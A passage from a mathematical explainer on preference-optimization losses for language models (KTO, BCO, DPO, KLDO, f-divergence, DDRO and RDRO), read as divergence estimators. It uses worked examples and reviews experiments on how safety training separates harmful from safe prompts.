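| Hard | bad | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.90 | −0.73 |

Even when the model is already optimal, BCO's shared shift leads it to predict that users will like the good output 57% of the time on the easy prompt and 85% on the hard one, when the true figure is 73% for both. On the easy prompt, BCO also underestimates how often users will like the bad output, so its gradient pushes both outputs' probabilities up, but they can't both rise because they sum to one. The good output already has a probability of 98.5%, and the net effect is to make the bad output more likely, which moves the model away from its optimum.

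With a shared KL, KTO treats the good output on the easy prompt as a slight loss. The error matters less than in BCO, because the reference point affects only the size of KTO's updates. With equal weights, KTO raises the probability of any output that most users like and lowers that of any output that most users dislike, whatever the value of $\hat z_0$. For the same reason, it doesn't stop at the optimal model either, but keeps moving probability towards the good outputs.

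Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a prompt-dependent shift in the true reward, which makes no difference to DPO, changes the value that KTO's formula assigns to each output if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest that this sensitivity may help explain why people prefer KTO's outputs to DPO's. The sensitivity is useful if the level of the reward reflects users' opinions, but the normaliser also shifts that level for reasons unrelated to users. One constant is adequate when prompts are of similar difficulty, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ then varies little. It is least adequate for a dataset that mixes prompts the model nearly always answers well with prompts it nearly always fails.

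## In what sense do these losses estimate a divergence?

KTO came from psychology and BCO from classification, but both losses depend on how much the liked outputs differ from the disliked ones. If people rated outputs at random, the two groups would look alike, and neither loss could fall below its starting value. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* proves that the lowest possible loss for each method is a known constant minus a divergence between $p^+$ and $p^-$. The proof assumes that the log-ratio reward can take any value on any output, but a generative model's rewards are constrained because its probabilities must sum to one on every prompt.

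### The best gap a scorer can open

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. They make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the liked samples, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the disliked ones:

$$p^+ = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1), \qquad p^- = (0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = (0.35,\ 0.3,\ 0.35).$$

The reference model here is the average of the other two distributions. This would happen if users rated the reference model's own outputs and liked half of them.

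A scorer $T$ is any function that assigns a number to each output. If scores must lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the gap between the two groups' average scores is largest when A scores $\tfrac12$ and C scores $-\tfrac12$. If B scores 0, the averages are 0.25 for the liked samples and −0.25 for the disliked ones, a gap of 0.5. B's score doesn't affect the gap, because B is equally common in both groups. This largest gap is the total variation between $p^+$ and $p^-$.

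Every f-divergence has a similar formula, called its variational form. It uses the convex conjugate of $f$, which is $f^*(t) = \sup_u\,[ut - f(u)]$. By this definition, $f(u) \ge ut - f^*(t)$ for every $t$. Set $u = P(y)/Q(y)$ and $t = T(y)$, multiply by $Q(y)$ and sum over the outputs:

$$D_f(P \Vert Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[T(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[f^*(T(y))\big].$$

The two sides are equal when $T(y) = f'(P(y)/Q(y))$, so the divergence is the highest value the right-hand side can take over all scorers $T$. Computing a divergence from its definition requires the probability of every output under both distributions, which nobody knows for liked and disliked text. The right-hand side can be estimated by averaging over samples from $D^+$ and $D^-$.

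### KTO and BCO as searches for the best scorer

With both class weights at 1, and with separate averages over the liked and disliked sets, the KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta - \beta z_0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[1 - \sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta)\big].$$

Since $1 - \sigma(-a) = \sigma(a)$, the second term is the average of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta - \beta z_0)$ over the disliked samples. Now let $T = \sigma(\hat r_\theta - \beta z_0) - \tfrac12$, which always lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The loss becomes

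$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = 1 - \big(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[T]\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p^+, p^-).$$

The bracket is the gap from the total-variation formula. In the example, the loss starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.5.

For BCO, let $T = \sigma(\hat r_\theta - \delta)$, the predicted chance of a like. The loss is the negative of $\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\log T] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[\log(1 - T)]$. Each output contributes $p^+\log T + p^-\log(1-T)$ to this sum, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

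$$\frac{p^+}{T} = \frac{p^-}{1-T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T^* = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

In the example the best predictions for A, B and C are 86%, 50% and 14%. Writing $M$ for the average of the two distributions, so that $p^+ + p^- = 2M$, and substituting $T^*$ back gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\!\left[\log\frac{p^+}{2M}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\!\left[\log\frac{p^-}{2M}\right] = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p^+, p^-) - \log 4.$$

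The lowest BCO loss is therefore $\log 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$. In the example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.198, so the lowest loss is 0.990. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, states this formula with a minus sign before $\mathbb{E}[\log(1-T)]$. The expression would then have no maximum, because it would grow without limit as $T$ approached 1. The appendix proof has the correct plus sign.

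### What DPO estimates

For DPO, *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* proves only an inequality. If no reward exceeds $m$ in absolute value, the lowest DPO loss is at least $-2m\,\mathrm{TV}(p^+, p^-)$. This bound is uninformative because the DPO loss is never negative. According to the paper, the quantity that DPO estimates has no closed form connecting it to a known divergence.

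There is one, however, when the winner and the loser are independent draws from $p^+$ and $p^-$. Write $R(y) = p^+(y)/p^-(y)$ for the density ratio. Output $i$ beats output $j$ with probability $p^+(i)\,p^-(j)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p^+(j)\,p^-(i)$. The loss on these two outputs is lowest when the difference between their rewards is the log of the ratio of those probabilities, which is $\log R(i) - \log R(j)$. A reward of $\log R$ plus any constant achieves this for every pair at once, and substituting it gives

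$$\min \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log 2 - \mathrm{JS}\big(p^+ \otimes p^-,\; p^- \otimes p^+\big),$$

where $p^+ \otimes p^-$ is the distribution of (winner, loser) pairs and $p^- \otimes p^+$ is the same distribution with the order swapped. Under these conditions DPO measures how easily one can tell which member of a pair won. In the example this divergence is 0.329, so the loss can fall from 0.693 to 0.364.

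The formula also explains a simulation in the paper, in which the researchers moved apart the means of two normal distributions with variance 1. The DPO quantity levelled off before total variation, Jensen-Shannon or KL, and they concluded that DPO would be poor at registering large differences between safe and harmful outputs. A pair of samples is easier to classify than a single one. For these distributions, classifying an ordered pair is exactly as easy as classifying one sample from distributions whose means are 1.41 times as far apart. DPO therefore gets close to its limit sooner, but its optimal scorer is still $\log R$.

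### KLDO

KL keeps growing after the other divergences have flattened out. In the simulation, when the means are 2 apart, total variation is 0.68 and KL is 2. When they are 4 apart, total variation is 0.95 and KL is 8. None of the existing losses estimated KL between liked and disliked outputs, so the researchers built one that does, called KLDO (KL-Divergence Optimizer).

They start from a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975. For any scorer $T$, tilt $Q$ towards high scores to make a new distribution $G(y) = Q(y)\,e^{T(y)} / \mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$. A short rearrangement gives

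$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert G) = \mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big]\Big).$$

The left side can't be negative, so the bracket never exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q)$. It reaches that value when $G = P$, which means $T = \log(P/Q)$ plus any constant. Using the log-ratio reward as the scorer gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\hat r_\theta\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta}\big],$$

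whose lowest value is $-\mathrm{KL}(p^+ \Vert p^-)$, or −0.896 in the example. KLDO has no reference point. Adding 5 to every reward lowers the first term by 5 and raises the second by 5, so the overall level doesn't matter.

At the start of training every log-ratio reward is zero. The amount by which each loss can fall from there is the divergence itself, or twice the divergence for BCO:

| Loss | At the start | Lowest value | Possible fall |
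|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1.000 | 0.500 | total variation, 0.500 |
| BCO | 1.386 | 0.990 | twice Jensen-Shannon, 0.396 |
| DPO, independent pairs | 0.693 | 0.364 | Jensen-Shannon between ordered pairs, 0.329 |
| KLDO | 0 | −0.896 | KL, 0.896 |

The gradient of KLDO is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\nabla \hat r_\theta\big] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta}\,\nabla \hat r_\theta\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[e^{\hat r_\theta}\big]}.$$

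In KLDO, every liked sample has a weight of 1 throughout training, however well the model has learned it. The weights of the disliked samples also average 1, but most of the weight goes to outputs to which the model still gives high rewards. A disliked output whose reward is 2 higher than another's gets 7.4 times as much weight. KTO gives such outputs less weight, so a good answer disliked by mistake could do more harm in KLDO than in KTO.

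The fraction's denominator is an average over the whole disliked set, but training uses small batches, and averaging the fractions from each batch doesn't give the fraction of the averages. Suppose two disliked outputs are equally common and have rewards of 0 and −2. Their correct weights are 1.76 and 0.24. In batches with one disliked sample each, the numerator and the denominator contain the same $e^{\hat r_\theta}$, which cancels, so both outputs get a weight of 1. Averaging over more batches doesn't correct this error. The researchers instead replace the denominator with a moving average over recent batches, a remedy taken from Belghazi and colleagues' 2018 method for estimating mutual information with a neural network. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the older batches reflect an earlier state of the model.

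### A loss for any f-divergence

The same substitution works for the whole family. A scorer in the variational form may only take values for which $f^*$ is finite, whereas the log-ratio reward can be any number, so an increasing function $g$, called the link, converts one into the other. The result is the f-divergence optimizer, or FDO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[g(\hat r_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[f^*\big(g(\hat r_\theta)\big)\big].$$

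*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss's lowest value as $-D_f(p^+ \Vert p^-)$, correcting another sign error in the 2025 version. It also proposes a standard link for each divergence and extends the approach to outputs with numerical scores.

The best scorer is $f'(R)$, so the best reward solves $g(\hat r) = f'(R)$. Working this out for five of their choices gives:

| Divergence | Link $g(\hat r)$ | Best reward |
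|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log 2 - \log(1 + e^{-\hat r})$ | $\log R$ |
| KL | $\hat r$ | $\log R + 1$ |
| Reverse KL | $-e^{-\hat r}$ | $\log R$ |
| Hellinger | $1 - e^{-\hat r}$ | $\tfrac12 \log R$ |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $\hat r$ | $2(R - 1)$ |

The first three divergences lead to the same reward, apart from a constant. Hellinger leads to the same reward at half the scale, which is equivalent to doubling $\beta$. Only Pearson's reward differs by more than a constant or a scale factor. For an output with $R = 6$, its best reward is 10, compared with 1.79 for Jensen-Shannon. With a suitable link, any smooth, strictly convex $f$ can give $\log R$, so the choice of divergence alone doesn't determine the ideal model. It does affect how much weight each sample gets during training, which could matter more than the ideal model when data is limited.

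### Alignment consistency

A loss could estimate a divergence perfectly and still be useless if the scorer it found did not produce a good model. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* therefore defines a second property. A method is alignment consistent if its optimal model has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,h\big(R(x,y)\big), \qquad R(x,y) = \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)},$$

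where $h$ never decreases and isn't constant. The more common an output is among the likes relative to the dislikes, the more its probability grows relative to that of other outputs. For KLDO and BCO, setting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equal to $\log R$ gives $h(R) = R^{1/\beta}$. The same function holds for DPO with independent pairs, a case the paper leaves open.

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the density ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 2.1, 0.3 and 0.058, and dividing by the sum gives

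$$\pi^* \approx (0.854,\ 0.122,\ 0.024).$$

This is sharper than $p^+$, in which A has a probability of 0.6, because the density ratio reflects evidence from the dislikes as well as the likes. B is equally common among the likes and the dislikes, but it loses more than half its probability because A's probability rises and the total must remain 1. If the reference model had matched $p^-$ instead, the result would have been exactly $p^+$.

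The sharpening depends strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, A gets 0.659. The paper's experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the density ratio to the tenth power. An output twice as common among the likes as among the dislikes then gains by a factor of 1,024 relative to one equally common in both. Small chance differences in who rated which outputs could therefore have a large effect on the ideal model, if training ever reached it.

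For KTO, $h$ is infinite when $R$ is above 1 and zero when $R$ is below 1. This is best read as a limit in which all the probability goes to outputs that are more common among the likes, so in the example the model always produces A. The paper says that all the methods return to the reference model as $\beta$ grows, but this doesn't hold for KTO's formula, which gives the same infinite or zero values of $h$ for every finite $\beta$.

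### When the scorer has to be a model

The consistency proofs start with the best unrestricted scorer, set the log-ratio reward equal to it and solve for the model. The resulting probabilities usually don't sum to one, so the last step divides them by $Z(x)$. This changes the reward to $\log R - \beta\log Z(x)$, which no longer equals the best unrestricted scorer.

With a single prompt, KLDO and BCO still work despite this. In the example, $\log Z$ is 0.90, so every reward is 0.90 too low. A shift that is the same for all outputs does not affect KLDO, and BCO can cancel it by setting $\delta = -0.90$. BCO's rule of setting $\delta$ midway between the two average rewards gives exactly this value here because the example is symmetric.

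KTO can't reach its theoretical minimum of 0.5, because that would require an infinite reward for A. A's probability starts at 0.35 and can't exceed 1, so with $\beta = 1$ its reward can't exceed $\log(1/0.35) \approx 1.05$. If the reference point is the exact KL divergence, the lowest loss any model can achieve is about 0.72. But KTO treats the reference point as constant when computing gradients, so training continues past the model with the lowest loss towards one that always produces A, for which the loss is 0.75.

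FDO has no adjustable constant, which greatly affects its KL version. With the standard link, this loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\hat r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[e^{\hat r_\theta - 1}]$. Its gradient contains no fraction, so it avoids the minibatch bias of KLDO. But the reward that minimizes it is $\log R + 1$, which no model's log-ratio reward can equal in the example. The best achievable model is about (0.670, 0.259, 0.070), whereas the consistency formula gives 0.854 for A. Its loss is 0.02, well above the theoretical minimum of −0.896.

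With several prompts, KLDO has the same difficulty, since it ignores only a shift that all prompts share. Add a second prompt with the same $p^+$ and $p^-$, on which the reference model already gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. For this prompt $\log Z$ is 1.70. If the two prompts are equally common, the lowest KLDO loss is −0.843, compared with −0.896 for an unrestricted scorer:

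| Prompt | Probability of A in the reference model | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.854 | 0.882 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

The errors are small in this case, and they have the same cause as those from BCO's shared shift and KTO's shared reference point.

The paper defines $D^+$ and $D^-$ by splitting triples of a prompt, a liked answer and a disliked answer, so both sets contain the same prompts equally often. Individually rated data may not have this property. In real logs, easy prompts may supply 80% of the likes and 20% of the dislikes. The prompts alone then create a total variation of 0.6 between the two sets, even if every answer to a given prompt were equally good. An unconstrained scoring function could capture this difference by giving high scores to every answer to an easy prompt, but a log-ratio reward can't, since a model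 that makes some answers to a prompt more probable must make others less probable. The divergence between the two sets would then include a part that no model could reach.

### Whose divergence is it?

The total variation of 0.5 in the example measures how much the liked and disliked samples differ, so training the model does not change it. Training only brings the loss closer to its limit. If a developer's KTO loss ends at 0.6 on one dataset and 0.8 on another, the first dataset may simply have clearer ratings. The fact that KL is larger than Jensen-Shannon is not evidence that KLDO is better, because both losses lead to the same ideal model.

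The training loss is unreliable even as a measurement of the data. A dataset contains a tiny sample of all possible answers, and two long answers are almost never identical, so hardly any text appears in both $D^+$ and $D^-$. If none does, the two empirical distributions have a total variation of 1, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of $\log 2$ and an infinite KL divergence, even if the ratings were random. A large enough model could memorise the ratings, which would bring the KTO and BCO losses close to zero and let the KLDO loss fall without limit. One would have to evaluate the trained scorer on unseen ratings to learn about $p^+$ and $p^-$ themselves.

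### Separating safe prompts from harmful ones

The theory was meant to explain a pattern others had noticed in chat models. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation. In models trained to refuse dangerous requests, the representations of safe and harmful prompts form separate clusters, while in the base models, before that training, they overlap.

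Their explanation begins with two kinds of data. In compliance-refusal data, the liked answer to a safe prompt is helpful and the disliked answer is a refusal, while for a harmful prompt the refusal is liked and the compliant answer is disliked. Ordinary preference data labels answers to harmful prompts the same way, but both answers to a safe prompt are helpful and the liked one is merely better. The researchers prove that one could use an alignment-consistent model's answers to classify prompts as safe or harmful, and that compliance-refusal data makes this classification more confident than preference data does. For example, suppose the refusal given to a harmful prompt is six times as probable under the distribution of refusals as under the distribution of compliant answers. With $h(R) = R$, their formula gives a confidence of 97% for compliance-refusal data and 86% for preference data.

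The proof leaves out the normalisers, although they can differ between the safe and harmful cases. It also concerns the probabilities of answers, so it doesn't establish that the hidden representations of prompts form clusters. The paper relies on experiments for that claim.

The researchers combined 628 harmful prompts with 628 safe ones and trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO. They then fitted a normal distribution to the representations of each kind of prompt and computed the Bhattacharyya distance between the two. This is the negative log of an overlap coefficient, so a distance of 2 corresponds to an overlap of 0.14 and a distance of 6 to an overlap of 0.002. These are the distances in the paper's first version, after training on compliance-refusal data:

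| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 2.10 | 2.91 | 3.71 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.01 | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.43 | 4.42 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 10.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 5.01 | 8.94 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 4.25 | 11.77 | 9.19 |

Training increased the distance in 19 of the 20 cases, all except DPO on Mistral-7B. BCO and KLDO usually separated the prompts more than KTO and DPO did, though BCO separated them least on Llama2-7B. Models with greater separation also tended to resist adversarial prompts better. The correlation was moderate, and since it pools different models and methods, it doesn't show that separation causes the resistance.

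The distance also depended on the kind of data. On Llama3.2-1B, the four methods reached distances of only 2.5 to 2.9 with preference data. Switching to compliance-refusal data raised the distance by 15% for DPO, 27% for KTO, 133% for BCO and 127% for KLDO, and improved resistance to attacks for all four.

This agrees with the theorem, but how the two datasets are built is a simpler explanation. In the compliance-refusal data, the same refusal sentence is the liked answer to every harmful prompt and the disliked answer to every safe one, so a model must tell the two kinds of prompt apart to fit the ratings. In the preference data, a refusal is never the wrong answer, so a model can do well on the harmful prompts by becoming more likely to refuse in general. Almost any loss that uses both likes and dislikes should show the same difference.

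The researchers attribute the weaker separation under KTO to total variation, which they consider less sensitive than KL or Jensen-Shannon when two distributions are already far apart. Later results from Haldar and colleagues make this doubtful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of data with six versions of FDO as well as the older losses. The distance was 2.48 before training, and afterwards it was:

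| Divergence | FDO | Older loss with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 17.33 | |
| Reverse KL | 14.34 | |
| Total variation | 13.46 | KTO, 5.99 |
| Hellinger | 10.89 | |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.14 | BCO, 8.53 |
| KL | 8.29 | |

Total variation separated the prompts much more than KL did, but two losses that both estimate total variation differed by more than a factor of two. KL and reverse KL also differed widely, even though their ideal rewards are the same apart from a constant. Most of these differences must come from something other than the divergence, and the obvious candidates are the link, the reference point and the weight each loss gives to individual samples. Haldar and colleagues don't claim that one divergence is best, and they expect the choice to affect training when data is limited.

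## Can the model be trained to match the liked samples themselves?

BCO and KLDO lead to a model that is more extreme than the samples people liked. In the three-output example, A makes up 60% of the likes, but with $\beta = 1$ the ideal model produces A 85% of the time, and KTO keeps raising that share until the model produces only A. A more modest aim is to match $p^+$ itself, so that the model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and its answers look like a random draw from the ones people liked.

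*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) classifies alignment methods by their target distribution and how they approximate it. Most theory has dealt with the approximation. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that earlier convergence proofs show how well a method maximises a reward, but not why that reward should be maximised. It instead targets an ideal language model, but still assumes that people's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with hidden rewards tied to the ideal model's probabilities. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) drops this assumption too.

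They object to Bradley-Terry because preferences can run in a circle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 70%. Under Bradley-Terry, the three differences in reward would have to be equal. Since they sum to zero around the circle, each must be zero, which predicts 50%. Bradley-Terry therefore can't represent these preferences, but that doesn't imply it trains a worse model. If all three comparisons are equally common, each output wins half the time, so $p^+$ and $p^-$ are both uniform. A method that matches $p^+$ would treat the three outputs as equally good, and so would DPO.

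DPO also has a definite limit when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, because its best reward for independent winners and losers is still the log of their density ratio. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also proves this result about the reward. The disagreement is over which model training should converge to.

### DDRO and the leftover distribution

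Suppose people rate the reference model's own outputs and like a fraction $\alpha$ of them on every prompt. The reference model is then a mixture of the two distributions:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \alpha\,p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y \mid x).$$

If the trained model $\pi_\theta$ were equal to $p^+$, removing its share from the mixture would leave exactly $p^-$. For any other model, the same subtraction gives a guess at the disliked distribution, $\tilde\pi_\theta = (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \alpha\pi_\theta)/(1-\alpha)$. Dividing this guess by the model's own probability gives

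$$g_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\tilde\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) trains the model until $g_\theta$ matches the true ratio $g^* = p^-/p^+$. In the example, where $\alpha$ is 0.5, $g_\theta$ starts at 1 for all three outputs, and the targets are 1/6 for A, 1 for B and 6 for C.

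One could estimate $p^+$ and $p^-$ separately and divide, but *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) explains that in text the errors of the two estimates accumulate and the result is rarely usable. DDRO instead fits the ratio directly, with a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $f$, this is the height of $f$ at the true ratio above the tangent drawn at the estimated one:

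$$\mathrm{Breg}_f(g^* \Vert g_\theta) = f(g^*) - f(g_\theta) - f'(g_\theta)\,(g^* - g_\theta).$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The formula contains the unknown $g^*$, but averaging over liked outputs removes the difficulty. The term $f(g^*)$ doesn't depend on the model, and since $p^+ g^* = p^-$, the average of $f'(g_\theta)\,g^*$ over liked outputs equals the average of $f'(g_\theta)$ over disliked ones. Up to a constant, the loss is

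$$\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[f'(g_\theta)\,g_\theta - f(g_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[f'(g_\theta)\big],$$

which needs only separate averages over the two sets. Higuchi and Suzuki choose $f(u) = u\log u - (1+u)\log(1+u)$, which turns it into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log(1 + g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log(1 + 1/g_\theta)\big].$$

When $\alpha = 0.5$, $1 + g_\theta$ equals $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so the loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\log\pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[\log\tilde\pi_\theta]$ plus a constant. DDRO therefore does ordinary supervised training on the liked outputs while fitting the leftover distribution $\tilde\pi_\theta$ to the disliked ones. KTO and BCO lower an output's probability because it is disliked, whereas DDRO lowers it only until the leftover distribution produces that output as often as it appears among the disliked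 samples. This is why the probability of C falls from 0.35 to 0.1 and stays there.

### What consistency promises

A method is statistically consistent if the trained model converges to its target as the number of samples $n$ grows. Higuchi and Suzuki's proof of consistency has three steps. First, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least a multiple of the squared error in the ratio, because $f$ curves upwards. Second, an error in the model's probabilities implies an error in the ratio. Third, the loss measured on a dataset approaches the true loss for all models in the family at once, typically at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the gap. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss. If no setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p^+$, more data can't remove all of the error.

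Supervised training on the liked outputs alone also converges to $p^+$, and it needs no assumption about the reference model. Adding the dislikes doesn't change what the model converges to, but it can reduce the amount of data needed. In the example, the share of A in $n$ likes estimates A's probability under $p^+$ with variance $0.24/n$. If the mixture assumption holds, that probability is also 0.7 minus A's probability among the dislikes, so $n$ dislikes give a second estimate, with variance $0.09/n$. Weighting the two estimates optimally gives a variance of $0.065/n$, about what $3.7n$ likes would give on their own.

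The error measure, which is the squared difference in probability averaged over liked outputs, is also a weak test for text. If every liked answer to a prompt has a probability below $10^{-40}$, which is normal for 100 tokens, a model that never produced any of them would have an error below $10^{-80}$. The theorem correctly describes the limit of unlimited data, but a small error by this measure is little evidence that a model writes well.

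### Where likes and dislikes do not overlap

$g^*$ is infinite for outputs that appear only among the dislikes and zero for those that appear only among the likes. Long texts come close to these extremes even when both distributions could produce them. If $p^-$ gives each of 100 tokens twice the probability that $p^+$ does, the ratio for the whole answer is $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

Statisticians knew of this problem before anyone trained language models this way. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) shows that the accuracy of a standard ratio estimator depends on the largest value of the true ratio, which can be infinite even for two normal distributions. In simulations for *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025), the standard method reliably picked out the relevant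 variables only when the ratio was bounded. Higuchi and Suzuki's theorem likewise assumes that $g_\theta$ stays in a bounded interval where the loss isn't too steep.

During training, ratios near zero cause DDRO more trouble than large ones. Let $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and take $\alpha = 0.5$. The loss pushes down a disliked sample's log-probability with strength $\rho/(2-\rho)$. This strength is 1 at the start, 19 when the output has become 1.9 times as probable, and 199 at 1.99 times. Beyond a factor of 2, the leftover probability is negative and the loss is undefined. Text reaches this limit quickly, since making each of 100 tokens 1% more probable multiplies the probability of the answer by 2.7. Outputs that appear only among the likes have a target of exactly $\rho = 2$, so a single disliked answer that resembles them can produce an enormous gradient.

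Higuchi and Suzuki observed gradient spikes. To prevent these spikes, they pass each sample's loss through $S(z) = \log\sigma(z)$, which flattens out for large losses. They compared four choices for $S$, and the spikes appeared only when they left the loss unchanged.

But Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that the consistency proof covers the original loss, whereas DDRO in practice trains with the modified one. This can change the result substantially, as in the three-output example. With $S$ in place, a liked sample has a weight of $\rho/(2+\rho)$, which shrinks as the output becomes rarer, so the likes for C count for less as its probability falls. Within the range where the ratio isn't negative, the lowest loss is at $(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ instead of $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$, so the stabilised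 method gives A the highest probability allowed and never produces C.

DDRO's full formula also contains a KL penalty to stop the model from forgetting what it learned before. An active penalty would also pull the optimum away from $p^+$, and the consistency theorem holds with the penalty set to zero. In practice the penalty has no effect, because Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient.

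### RDRO caps the ratio

Yamada and colleagues' solution was to compare one distribution with a mixture that already contains it. They call the result the relative density ratio:

$$r^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{\alpha\,p^+(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,p^-(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The denominator is at least $\alpha p^+$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it lies between 0 and 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions that move apart. The ordinary ratio quickly becomes very large, while the relative ratio stays bounded and is less sensitive to errors where data are scarce.

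Under the mixture assumption, the denominator of the capped ratio is the reference model. Takahashi and colleagues use this in Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), which models the ratio as $r_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the example, the target ratios are 1.71, 1 and 0.29, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To fit the ratio, they take the same Bregman divergence and average it over the reference model's outputs instead of the liked ones. Write $T_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the log-ratio reward with $\beta = 1$, and $\varphi(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. The loss is

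$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\varphi(T_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\varphi(T_\theta) - T_\theta\big].$$

This is BCO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and no shift, except that outputs of the reference model take the place of the disliked ones. It trains a classifier to tell liked outputs from typical ones. The last step replaces the average over the reference model by $\alpha$ times the average over likes plus $1-\alpha$ times the average over dislikes, which gives the final loss:

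$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\varphi(T_\theta) - T_\theta\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\varphi(T_\theta)\big].$$

The best unrestricted scorer for this loss is $\log(p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For KLDO and BCO, turning the best scorer into a model required dividing by a normaliser $Z(x)$ that differs between prompts. Here, multiplying $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by the ratio $p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives $p^+$, which sums to one on every prompt. The normaliser is therefore always 1, and RDRO needs no reference point to compensate for it.

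The cap also limits the influence of each sample. The table shows how strongly a sample pushes its own log-probability up or down when $\alpha = 0.5$, for DDRO without its stabiliser and for RDRO:

| $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | DDRO, liked | DDRO, disliked | RDRO, liked | RDRO, disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | −0.05 | +0.86 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −0.33 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
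| 2 | +1 | no limit | 0 | −0.33 |
| 10 | +1 | undefined | −0.36 | −0.45 |

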